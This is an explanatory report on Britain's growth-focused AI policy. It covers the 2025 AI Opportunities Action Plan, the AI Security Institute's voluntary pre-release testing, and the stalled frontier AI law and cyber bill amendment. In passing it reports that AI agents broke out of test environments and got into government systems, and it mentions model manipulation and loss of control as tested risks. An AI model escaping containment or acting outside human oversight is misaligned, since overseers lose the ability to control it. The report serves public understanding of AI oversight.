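# AI safety and frontier regulation in Britain's growth-first AI agenda

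## Who makes AI policy in Britain, and what was the January 2025 action plan?

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) makes 50 recommendations for growing the British economy by building and using artificial intelligence. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for Keir Starmer's Labour government, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 13 January 2025. Ministers published a separate government response the same day, answering each recommendation and giving a date for it.

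Britain had no general AI law at the time. It had a set of principles for regulators, a recently founded institute that tested the most advanced models with their developers' permission, and a promise of legislation from the party that had just come to power. Clifford's growth plan added to these without replacing any of them.

### Sector regulators and non-binding principles

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided against both an AI law and a new AI regulator. Its white paper, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), left AI to the bodies that already supervised particular fields, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance. Each regulator was to apply five principles to AI in its own field: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability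 and governance; and contestability and redress (listed by the law firm Macfarlanes in *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?*).

The reasoning was that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on its use. Software that sorts holiday photographs may share much of its code with software that reads X-rays, but the X-ray software can miss a tumour, and a medical regulator is better placed than a general AI office to judge that risk.

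The five principles had no legal force. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained in her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that the framework would begin on a non-statutory basis, so that ministers could adjust it as they learned and "intervene further if necessary". Regulators could still enforce existing law, such as data protection law, against companies that used AI. But Britain had no binding rules (legal duties that a regulator or court can enforce) written specifically for AI developers.

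Within a year, DSIT had acknowledged a difficulty with applying this arrangement to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. One such model can be used in medical, banking and educational products at once. A regulator for any of those fields sees the product but has little power over the company that trained the model.

In February 2024, DSIT made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few developers of highly capable general-purpose systems, in its response to the consultation on the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but gave no date for them. It argued that acting before anyone properly understood the risks would lose Britain some of the benefits of AI and leave the government slow to adapt, so it would "legislate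 when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". In the meantime, it offered regulators £10 million to build AI expertise and asked several of them to publish their approach by 30 April 2024. A Conservative government paper had therefore raised the idea of binding rules for frontier developers some months before Labour campaigned on it.

### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

Sunak's other initiative, the first AI Safety Summit, dealt directly with frontier AI. He hosted it at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, 11 countries and the leading companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, also agreed to work together on safety evaluations.

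The most important evaluations here are pre-deployment evaluations, which take place before a model is released, while the company can still fix problems or hold the model back. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyber attack, or for safeguards that a user could easily get round. An outside body can do this only if the company gives it access to the unreleased model. The companies agreed at Bletchley to provide this access, though no law required them to.

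Britain's contribution was a public body to run the tests. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 26 October 2023. On 2 November, the summit's second day, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that an existing government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was becoming the new institute. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers, the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists.

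AISI has never been a regulator. Soon after the institute published its approach to testing, the trade association techUK (2024) told its members that AISI does not certify models as safe or unsafe, that it describes its work as a "supplementary layer of oversight", and that the developer decides whether to release a model. If AISI finds something alarming, it can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot stop the release.

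AISI is also not a statutory body, meaning a public body that is created by Act of Parliament and whose existence and powers do not depend on a minister's decision. It began as part of DSIT, and in 2026 the prime minister moved it to another department without needing a new law. A prime minister could also change its remit or close it without one.

### Labour's promise of 2024

Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Sector regulators would remain in charge of how banks, hospitals and employers use AI. The new legal duties would apply only to a few developers at the top of the supply chain, roughly where DSIT had found the gap in February. The manifesto did not specify the duties or who would enforce them. The government had still not settled the matter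 by September 2026, when, in a letter to a Commons committee chair, Narayan (2026) wrote of "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### What the action plan was

The new science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote in the foreword to the action plan that commissioning it had been one of his first acts in office. He presented it to Parliament as a command paper, a document that ministers can lay before Parliament without a vote and that does not make law. The plan was formally an independent report. Its recommendations were Clifford's, and only the government response committed ministers to anything.

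Clifford had close ties to government, though. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, and served for a time as the prime minister's adviser on AI. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic, a frontier AI company. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, wrote in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that it was a clear conflict of interest for him to hold this post while still chairing ARIA. Her complaint was about ARIA's independence, and Clifford took the Anthropic role long after he wrote the plan, so the appointment is not evidence that he had a conflict when he wrote it.

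Clifford argued that Britain starts from a strong position, with good university research, a lively startup scene and the headquarters of Google DeepMind, but that it must lead in both building and using AI to remain a world leader. Nobody can be certain how far AI will go, but he expected investment in computers, skills and existing tools to pay off even if progress slows. If progress continues, he thought only countries with a stake in advanced AI would help to shape the future of science and work. He called this an "asymmetric bet" because he judged the risks of investing and preparing too little to be much greater than the risks of doing too much. His comparison leaves out harm from the technology itself.

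The recommendations fall into three parts:

- **Laying the foundations.** This part covers computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. Clifford wanted the government to expand its public research computers at least twentyfold by 2030, to create "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get faster planning approval and power, and to open at least five valuable public datasets to researchers and companies. His recommendations on safety and on AISI are also here.
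- **Adoption across the economy.** Public bodies should quickly test AI products and spread the ones that work, and the government should encourage private firms to do likewise.
- **Being an "AI maker, not an AI taker".** Britain should have companies of its own at critical points in the AI industry and should be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI".

Clifford argued that the last of these aims would let Britain profit from advances in AI and gain influence over the values, safety and governance of future systems. On this view, a country's influence over safety comes from having a stake in the industry, whereas in the manifesto it would come from law.

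He also named four principles he had tried to follow. The first was to "be on the side of innovators", which meant the government should ask whether each element of the plan benefits people and organisations trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK. The second was to make the state a great customer, using its purchasing power to improve services and help British suppliers. The third was to "crowd in" capital and talent by making Britain attractive to private investors and skilled people. The last was to build on existing strengths and on promising fields such as robotics and AI for science.

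None of the four is about safety, and the first includes a test of who gains from a measure but not of who might be hurt. Clifford still gave safety some importance, listing AISI and a "proportionate, flexible regulatory approach" among the national strengths without which the plan's ambition "would not be credible". He presented safety work as something Britain already did well and could build on.

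### Who has been in charge

When the plan came out, most of the teams responsible for carrying it out were in one department, DSIT. Sunak had created it on 7 February 2023 from parts of the business and culture departments. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, from the professional body BCS, describes how Labour enlarged DSIT after the 2024 election by moving in the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, and the Incubator for AI, which makes AI tools for the civil service. DSIT therefore promoted the AI industry, drove the use of AI inside government and housed the institute that tested the industry's models. Kyle ran the department when the plan appeared, and Liz Kendall was the last to hold his post under Starmer.

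Starmer announced his resignation in June 2026. Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, became Labour leader on 17 July and prime minister on 20 July (Lawless, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*). The next day, his government announced that it would abolish DSIT. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), justifies this on the grounds that technology is not a separate sector of the economy and belongs inside the departments that can use it. The government divided the main AI functions into three groups and moved each to a different place.

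| Function | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI adoption in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI Growth Zones, research computing, adoption by business | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Government Digital Service, Incubator for AI | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

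Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in DSIT since September 2025, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July 2026, with a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department. He attends Cabinet but is not a full member. His official page, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists "AI strategy" and AISI among his Cabinet Office responsibilities and "AI policy" among his business responsibilities, but does not explain how strategy and policy are divided. Neither list mentions regulation by name, although he sent his September 2026 letter about AI regulation from the Cabinet Office.

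Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, chaired by Patrick Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. According to the press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce answers to Narayan and to the head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo, but Vallance answers directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce's remit in July was to transform public services and unlock growth. Narayan widened it in his October statement to include making the country resilient to AI's risks.

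Opinion on the reshuffle was divided. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, thought it had left AI policy the most fragmented area of all, and doubted how much of it the AI minister would oversee from day to day. The published list of Narayan's duties eases some of that doubt, since it covers AISI, the Taskforce and adoption in the public and private sectors. It does not cover the digital service or the incubator, which build much of what the government uses and now sit in a department that Ball describes as having little political clout. The Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, aligned salaries and lost productivity, and that they leave businesses and researchers uncertain about whom to deal with.

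On 30 November 2026 Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that its purpose was to unlock the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". Burnham announced it at a hearing before a committee of senior MPs, where he also credited Sunak with founding AISI and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

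## What did the action plan say about safety, frontier risk and binding rules?

Safety was not part of Clifford's brief. Under the terms of reference that DSIT published on 26 July 2024, he was to advise on building a globally competitive AI industry, getting businesses and public bodies to use more AI, and what would make that easier, including "regulatory reforms". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in them. In a DSIT statement to Parliament that day, Kyle said that the government would "enable the safe adoption of AI across the economy", but this aim was not in Clifford's terms of reference.

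Clifford himself brought safety into the plan. Section 1.4 of the version DSIT published is titled "Enabling safe and trusted AI development and adoption through regulation, safety and assurance". It contains recommendations 23 to 30 of the plan's 50, most of which are only loosely about safety. In recommendation 24, Clifford asked for copyright rules at least as competitive as the EU's, so that developers could train AI on existing works with less legal uncertainty. Recommendations 25 to 28 deal with sector regulators, and recommendation 30 concerns the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The other two are more directly about safety. Recommendation 23 covers AISI and frontier models, and recommendation 29 covers AI assurance, which means the tests, audits and certificates that show whether an AI system does what its maker claims.

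### Protection "without blocking the path"

Clifford began the section by praising Britain's "pro-innovation approach to regulation", the system of sector regulators and non-binding principles that Labour had inherited. He thought it gave Britain an advantage over "other more regulated jurisdictions" and wanted the government to preserve it.

He also argued that regulation can help or hurt growth, depending on its quality. Poor regulation could keep useful AI out of medicine, while clear rules give companies the confidence to invest. As evidence, he pointed to the growth of Britain's cyber security industry and to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed or adapted rules. He credited sandboxes with helping financial technology startups, citing a Bank for International Settlements study of how those firms raised money. These examples suggest that regulation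 can be good for business, but they don't show whether it made customers safer.

Clifford wrote that the government "must protect UK citizens from the most significant risks presented by AI" and must build public trust, with particular attention to marginalised groups. But he limited this duty by adding that ministers must fulfil it "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". He put no matching limit on growth, and did not write anywhere in the plan that adoption should stop short of exposing people to serious risks.

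The limit makes little difference to most safeguards. An extra month of checks on a medical product, for example, delays the product but doesn't block it. The limit would matter for a power to stop the release of a frontier model, because blocking is the purpose of that power. Clifford did not discuss whether Britain should have such a power.

### What ministers agreed to

These are DSIT's answers, taken from the table in the government response, to the six recommendations on AISI, regulators and assurance.

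| No. | What Clifford recommended | What ministers promised | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Keep supporting and growing AISI; quickly clarify how Britain will regulate frontier models | Agree. Confirm AISI's funding in spending reviews; consult on legislation about "critical risks"; intend to make AISI a statutory body | Spring 2025 |
| 25 | Commit to funding regulators so that they can build up AI expertise | Agree. Departments will ask their regulators what they need and how they will reduce AI risks and drive growth; DSIT will assess the answers | Spring 2025 |
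| 26 | Have every department that oversees a regulator include safe AI innovation in its guidance to that regulator | Agree, where departments find that this is an issue and the law allows such guidance | From spring 2025, then continuous |
| 27 | Speed up AI in priority sectors and set up schemes such as sandboxes | Agree. Identify priority sectors and suitable schemes; report progress by summer 2025 | From spring 2025, then continuous |
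| 28 | Require all regulators to publish each year how they have enabled AI-driven innovation and growth | Agree. Request this from regulators with significant AI activities; report progress by summer 2025 | From spring 2025, then continuous |
| 29 | Invest significantly in new assurance tools, including through AISI grants, and build government-backed ones | Agree. Seek to prioritise more money for AISI's grants programme; continue existing assurance work; explore ways to grow the AI safety market | Spring 2026 |

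Every row begins with "Agree", but in five of the six ministers agreed to less than Clifford had asked for. He wanted a commitment to fund regulators, some of which he thought had urgent gaps, and ministers offered to find out what regulators needed. He wanted to require an annual report from all regulators, and ministers said they would request one from some. On assurance, ministers replaced "investing significantly" with "seek to prioritise". Some of this caution is ordinary, because a department cannot promise much new money before the Treasury sets its budget in a spending review, and ministers can issue formal guidance to a regulator only where the law lets them.

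The softer wording set back growth as much as safety, because most of what Clifford wanted from regulators was help for innovators. The annual reports he proposed would have shown how long each regulator took to publish guidance and decide on licences, and how much it spent on AI work. He did not suggest counting the harms that a regulator had found or prevented. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, read this recommendation as making regulators responsible for securing growth as well as safety. If regulators still did too little for innovation, Clifford suggested that ministers consider letting a central body override sector rules to license trials of AI products, the only new statutory power he proposed in the plan.

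### Recommendation 23 and its answer

In recommendation 23, Clifford asked the government to help AISI expand its research on model evaluations, foundational safety (how to make AI systems safe in the first place) and societal resilience (how well society can withstand AI's effects). His reasons had much to do with national standing. He argued that AISI had been the first safety institute to evaluate frontier models before deployment, that its success brought Britain international influence, and that without continued investment it might lose its lead and its appeal to the best safety researchers.

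He then wrote two sentences about frontier regulation. He called it "essential to act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated", and said a top priority of "any such regulation" should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up.

This is a request for speed and certainty that leaves open how strict the rules should be. Ministers could have met it with either strict licensing or a light duty to report test results, as long as they announced their choice soon. Clifford did not specify which developers the rules should cover, what those developers would have to do, or who would enforce the rules. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025), another law firm's commentary, notes that the plan does not discuss possible AI legislation in detail.

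Clifford was more definite that the rules should not damage trust, presumably that of the AI companies, since AISI could test unreleased models only with their permission. He did not explain his reasoning, but a company may well show more to a scientific partner than to a body that can punish it. However, a legal duty to provide access would make AISI less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Clifford did not weigh these two considerations, and his top priority favours rules that the companies could accept.

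Ministers also promised two things that Clifford had not recommended. They said DSIT would "consult on proposed legislation" to give companies certainty, which would "help kickstart growth", and to protect people and assets from "critical risks" associated with the next generation of the most powerful models. They also said that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body".

The government response contains a stronger safety commitment on frontier AI than the plan does. That commitment came from Labour's manifesto, and ministers attached it to the recommendation it fitted best. Deloitte's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes both the consultation and the statutory AISI as existing intentions that the government had reconfirmed, and finds no specific new regulatory proposals in Clifford's text.

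The commitment was also loosely worded. A consultation does not oblige a government to introduce a bill. Ministers said only that they "intend" to make AISI a statutory body, which is weaker than a promise, and they did not describe its powers. They left its budget to later spending reviews, so there was no figure against which to check whether it had grown. The spring 2025 date applies to the whole row, and it is unclear which of the promises would be complete by then. Ministers also did not define "critical risks" or make clear whether a law aimed at the "next generation" would apply to models already on sale.

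The promise of legislation was also easy to miss, because it appears in a table near the end of the response rather than in the passage headed "Regulation". In that passage, ministers said only that they would set out their approach to AI regulation and keep the copyright regime competitive. Starmer did not mention the legislation in his foreword, and Kyle left it out of his written statement to Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). "We have led the world on AI safety," Kyle wrote, adding that Britain now had a responsibility to lead in seizing AI's opportunities.

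Ministers' public statements that week were not quite consistent. Launching the plan on 13 January, Starmer (2025) said in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it". He wanted proportionate rules based on science. That is compatible with holding a consultation, but it is hard to reconcile with Clifford's plea for quick clarity, since nobody can say when the government will understand AI well enough to regulate it.

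Three days later, in a House of Lords debate reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), the Conservative peer Lord Markham asked when the AI bill would come. Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, replied that the government would carry out its manifesto commitment by "placing binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models". This was much firmer than anything Starmer or Kyle had said at the launch, but Vallance gave no date.

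### The asymmetric bet

Clifford's case for moving fast rests on his asymmetric bet, the judgement that Britain risks more by investing too little in AI than by investing too much. This is a fairly strong argument for public spending on computers and training, where the government can lose roughly what it spends. It is a weaker argument for fast adoption or light regulation, which Clifford also wanted. A badly tested system can wrongly stop someone's benefits, and a dangerous model can hurt people who have never used it. These losses don't depend on how much is invested. Clifford did not estimate them, so his comparison cannot show that moving fast is less risky.

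The same reasoning could also support a much larger effort on frontier safety. If progress slows, the government will have spent some money on research and used some parliamentary time on a law it did not urgently need. If progress continues and Britain has neither the research nor the law, the harm could be far greater. Clifford thought that experts, on balance, expected rapid progress. He noted that developers in 2024 trained frontier models with 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2019, and that similar growth was likely by 2029. People who worry about frontier AI cite the same trend, but Clifford used it to argue for British companies at the frontier, though he also counted "underpreparing" among the dangers and wanted AISI to grow.

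Starmer applied a version of the argument to public services. He said new technology can provoke "a sort of fear, an inhibition", so that people miss a massive opportunity because of "fears of a small risk", when the "far bigger risk" was being left behind by others. Clifford had been comparing levels of national investment, whereas Starmer was talking about the attitudes of people who run public bodies. He assumed that the risks worrying them were small. That is probably true of a tool that summarises meetings, but an official has good reason to hesitate over one that helps decide whom to investigate for fraud.

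Clifford's conclusion has a similar gap. It said government must "be prepared to absorb some risk in the context of uncertainty", but did not specify the kind of risk. Elsewhere, the plan used the idea in two different ways. Clifford wanted the state to tolerate scientific and technical risk when it backed young AI companies, which might lose taxpayers' money. He also wanted his proposed central licensing body to have a "higher risk tolerance" than existing regulators and to take on liability for the products it licensed. The products he had in mind for sandboxes included driverless cars, drones and robots. The state could compensate a pedestrian injured by one of these, but the public would still bear the risk of injury.

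### The dangers missing from the text

Concern about frontier AI centres on two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse includes using a capable model to carry out a cyber attack or develop a weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight in a way that people cannot readily stop. Clifford described neither, but he praised the work of AISI, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, lists chemical, biological and cyber risks among the subjects of AISI's tests, along with the ability of models to manipulate people.

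He did name some more ordinary risks. He asked the government to address the energy use and security of data centres, consider privacy and national security before releasing public data, and help people retrain because AI would replace some jobs. But he never listed the "most significant risks" from which government must protect citizens. ABC News' launch-day article *Britain's PM unveils AI strategy, vows to rip up red tape* was more specific than he was about AISI's purpose, reporting that the institute studied the most advanced models and "the existential but far-off risks they pose".

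The omission is most noticeable in the plan's third part, on building frontier AI in Britain. Clifford predicted there that "agentic" systems, which would reason, plan and act to achieve an objective a person had given them, would arrive very soon. Anyone explaining loss of control would start from much the same description and then ask what happens when the system pursues its objective in a way nobody wanted. Clifford moved on to the economic consequences. He added that whoever decides how these systems operate, "including their approach to safety", would have huge influence over people's lives. This is an argument for Britain being among the decision-makers, but it doesn't explain the hazards.

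He certainly knew about the risks, since TIME identified him as vice-chair of AISI's advisory board. His silence probably has more to do with his growth brief and the government's separate plans for a frontier law. Deloitte advised its readers to consider the plan alongside those existing commitments, which is a reasonable defence because a growth plan does not have to cover every danger in full.

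That defence is weaker for the third part, though. Clifford urged ministers to use "the full powers" of government to put British companies at the frontier, and they could not judge that advice properly without some account of what might go wrong there. DSIT's response referred to "critical risks" without explaining them. As a result, neither document gave Parliament or the public a clear idea of what the promised law was meant to prevent, or a standard for judging whether it was too weak.

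### Was safety built in, or only an aid to growth?

There is a good case that Clifford built safety into the plan. He listed British leadership on AI safety among the "crucial prerequisites" for making the most of AI, and put his recommendations about it in the part on foundations, alongside computing power and skills. He wanted the government to recruit exceptional researchers from abroad to AISI, among other places. On adoption, he asked for "robust evaluation" of pilot projects and for contracts that set standards. The plan also states the duty to protect citizens from serious risks without justifying it on economic grounds.

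But a prerequisite normally has to be in place before the next step can happen, and none of Clifford's recommendations for growth depends on a safety measure being in place first. He did not make support for a frontier company conditional on its letting AISI test its models, even though his proposed UK Sovereign AI unit would have had money, data and computing sites to offer in return. For government purchases of AI, he recommended a process that "only layers bureaucratic controls as the investment-size gets larger". This is a sensible way to protect public money but a flawed safety rule, because a cheap pilot can do serious harm if it affects people's medical care or their dealings with the police.

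Clifford considered AISI's leadership a prerequisite because it was useful for exploiting AI's opportunities. Elsewhere he gave similar reasons, writing that AISI brings Britain influence and that assurance exists "to increase trust and adoption". In the government response, ministers wrote that a good regulatory regime "will drive AI trust and adoption across the economy", and they called AI safety a domestic market they hoped to grow.

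Kyle argued this way when he presented the plan to the House of Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, told him that safety and innovation had to go together. Kyle promised to have "safety assured from the outset", because people who did not feel safe would not explore AI's potential with confidence. Warinder Juss, a Labour MP, later asked what specific steps he would take to make AI safe. Kyle mentioned AISI, a bill on data rights and the publication of the algorithms that departments use. He did not mention the frontier legislation that his department had promised that day.

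Hogan Lovells saw in the announcement a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth", and expected the coming frontier bill to be light and narrow so that it would not deter investors. That describes the emphasis fairly, but it does not prove that ministers had stopped caring about protection. Someone who wants the Treasury to fund safety research has good reason to stress its economic benefits, and public confidence may in fact help adoption. Arguing for safety on the grounds of growth is a problem only where the two conflict, because the argument then gives no reason to choose safety.

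Suppose AISI tested a new model and found it could help a novice attack a power station, a few weeks before companies and public bodies were due to start using it. Delay would cost the developer money and annoy its customers, and Britain might look like a less welcoming place to build AI. Clifford's only guidance for such a case is that government must protect citizens from the most significant risks without blocking the path to AI's potential, and here those two aims conflict. Until Parliament passed the law that ministers had promised to consult on, the company that made the model would still decide whether to release it.

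## What happened to the promised law on frontier AI?

By 6 December 2026, ministers had not introduced a law on frontier AI, nearly two years after promising to consult on one. They had proposed a narrower clause on AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services and their suppliers, and had begun seeking an international agreement on AI safety. That day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

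### The missed consultation of 2025

Ministers had said they would hold a consultation in spring 2025, but spring passed without one. A consultation is a modest first step in which a department publishes its proposals and asks for comments, and it does not require a vote in Parliament.

The Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill as they sought to align with Donald Trump's administration. In June it reported that Peter Kyle, then science secretary, planned a "comprehensive" AI bill for the next session of Parliament, which would cover copyright as well as safety.

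The wider scope made a quick law less likely. A bill covering only frontier developers would have directly affected very few companies. Including copyright brought in publishers, musicians and film-makers, who were already fighting the government over the use of their work to train AI.

The bill was still only "understood to be in development" in the autumn of 2025, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a law firm's commentary. It discussed a report of 25 September by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, on what the government could do if an AI system disrupted critical infrastructure or someone misused one on a large scale. The report found that ministers lacked "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and called the existing safeguards, which relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile".

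Those two findings concern different stages of an emergency, since testing a model before release may prevent one and crisis powers help after prevention has failed. The January 2025 promise did not specify whether the law would cover testing, crisis powers or both.

### Compulsory testing, explored and dropped

A government announces its main bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, so the speech of 13 May 2026, Starmer's last, was the natural place for the comprehensive bill that Kyle had planned. The *Kings Speech May 2026 Background Notes on Bills* (2026) include bills on police reform, the health service, railways, sporting events and the removal of peerages. Ministers introduced no frontier AI bill after the speech.

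On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had explored one of the stronger options, making companies submit their models for testing before launch, but that the work had lapsed. The requirement would have turned the companies' voluntary cooperation with AISI into a legal duty.

Under compulsory testing, ministers would have learned about a dangerous model in time to act, even though a duty to submit models would not by itself have let anyone stop a release. Companies also could not have avoided scrutiny by declining to take part.

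By the time the Guardian's story appeared, Burnham had replaced Starmer and abolished DSIT. In July, peers used an urgent question to press the new government on its funding and strategy for AI and science, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026).

The new ministers' position was unclear in September. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that early in the month they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. A week later the government rejected a proposed legal mechanism for switching off dangerous AI in an emergency. It argued that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if people could still use it elsewhere or another developer could build the same thing, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*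 (2026), which relays a BBC report.

That argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a model can help people design a weapon, blocking it in Britain will not stop someone in another country from using it. But if an AI agent is disrupting a British hospital's computers, cutting off its access would help the hospital even if the same model is still running abroad.

Parliament was also pressing for action. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called the law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee focused mainly on ordinary uses of AI, such as profiling prisoners and flagging workers for disciplinary action, but it found a problem that also affects frontier models: developers had too much freedom to pass legal liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations were often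 less powerful and less able to spot or prevent harm.

Two days later, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson as saying that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient. Narayan's letter to a Commons committee chair that month was similarly open-ended. Ministers had committed in January 2025 to proposing legislation, but twenty months later they would say only that they might need some.

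Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government that presented itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The public record supports this fairly well. Since January 2025 ministers had considered, at different times, a narrow law on critical risks and a broad one that included copyright, as well as compulsory tests before launch and national security restrictions on access.

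### The minister's statement of 12 October

Ministers changed their tone in October, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Ministers had also nearly lost some of their access to new American models. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with AISI, but then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Telegraph report of 11 October.

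Narayan made a written statement to Parliament the next day. He said the government had worked with the AI companies and Washington for several weeks to keep AISI's access, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland. AISI was now evaluating the latest models, among them Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. Most of what he then announced was work for the government itself:

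- **Cyber defence.** Officials would extend two pilots in which they had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments.
- **Incidents involving AI agents.** AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department would help to plan the government's response when an agent causes serious harm.
- **Verification.** The government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders check what companies claim about the development and operation of their systems.

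The cyber bill was the exception, since it could place new duties on companies. Narayan said ministers were considering how to strengthen it against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for example by finding ways to identify and report near misses and to share the lessons of AI incidents.

In the accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told frontier developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He had no legal power to make them comply and did not propose a law that would give him one.

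### The cyber bill before it covered AI

Ministers began the cyber bill for other reasons. It amends 2018 regulations that cover operators of essential services in fields such as energy, transport, water and health, along with online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing companies. These organisations must take security measures and report incidents, according to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith.

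The bill adds organisations to that list. In a Lords debate on 14 July 2026 that Westminster Brief reproduces, the government's spokesperson named three kinds: data centres above a certain size, companies that control large flows of electricity to or from smart appliances, and the larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. The Prime Minister's Office says organisations under the bill will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and will face tougher fines if they cut corners.

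The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill progressed slowly even though it was a government priority. According to the UK government's page on the bill, ministers announced it in the King's Speech of July 2024, published its main measures in April 2025 and introduced it on 12 November 2025. In the July 2024 speech, the government also promised in general terms to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but did not name a bill.

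The King's Speech of May 2026 carried the unfinished cyber bill into the new session, as Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reported. On 16 June MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have made the government publish a strategy on Britain's reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill then went to the House of Lords.

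In August the government proposed an addition that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular technology supplier on national security grounds, according to Martin (2026) in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. The minister could also order them to restrict, modify, disable or remove that supplier's products, and could keep the supplier's name secret. The government adapted the idea from the powers it had used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in Britain's 5G networks.

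Martin does not mention AI companies, but the power he describes applies to technology suppliers in general. If it extends to AI models, a minister could order an essential service to switch one off. Such an order would apply only to particular companies in critical sectors, so the power would be much narrower than the national kill switch that the government rejected a few weeks later. It would still meet some of the same need.

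### What the October clause would do

On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how cyber security incidents involving AI occur and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would then consult industry and set the details through secondary legislation.

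Secondary legislation means regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act. Parliament can usually accept or reject them but cannot amend them. Passing the cyber bill would therefore allow ministers to impose certain AI-related duties, but companies would not know exactly what those duties were until ministers published the regulations.

Smith (2026) read the clause as much more sweeping in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece for the website UnHerd. Smith wrote that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, and that ministers could impose sanctions on a company that refused.

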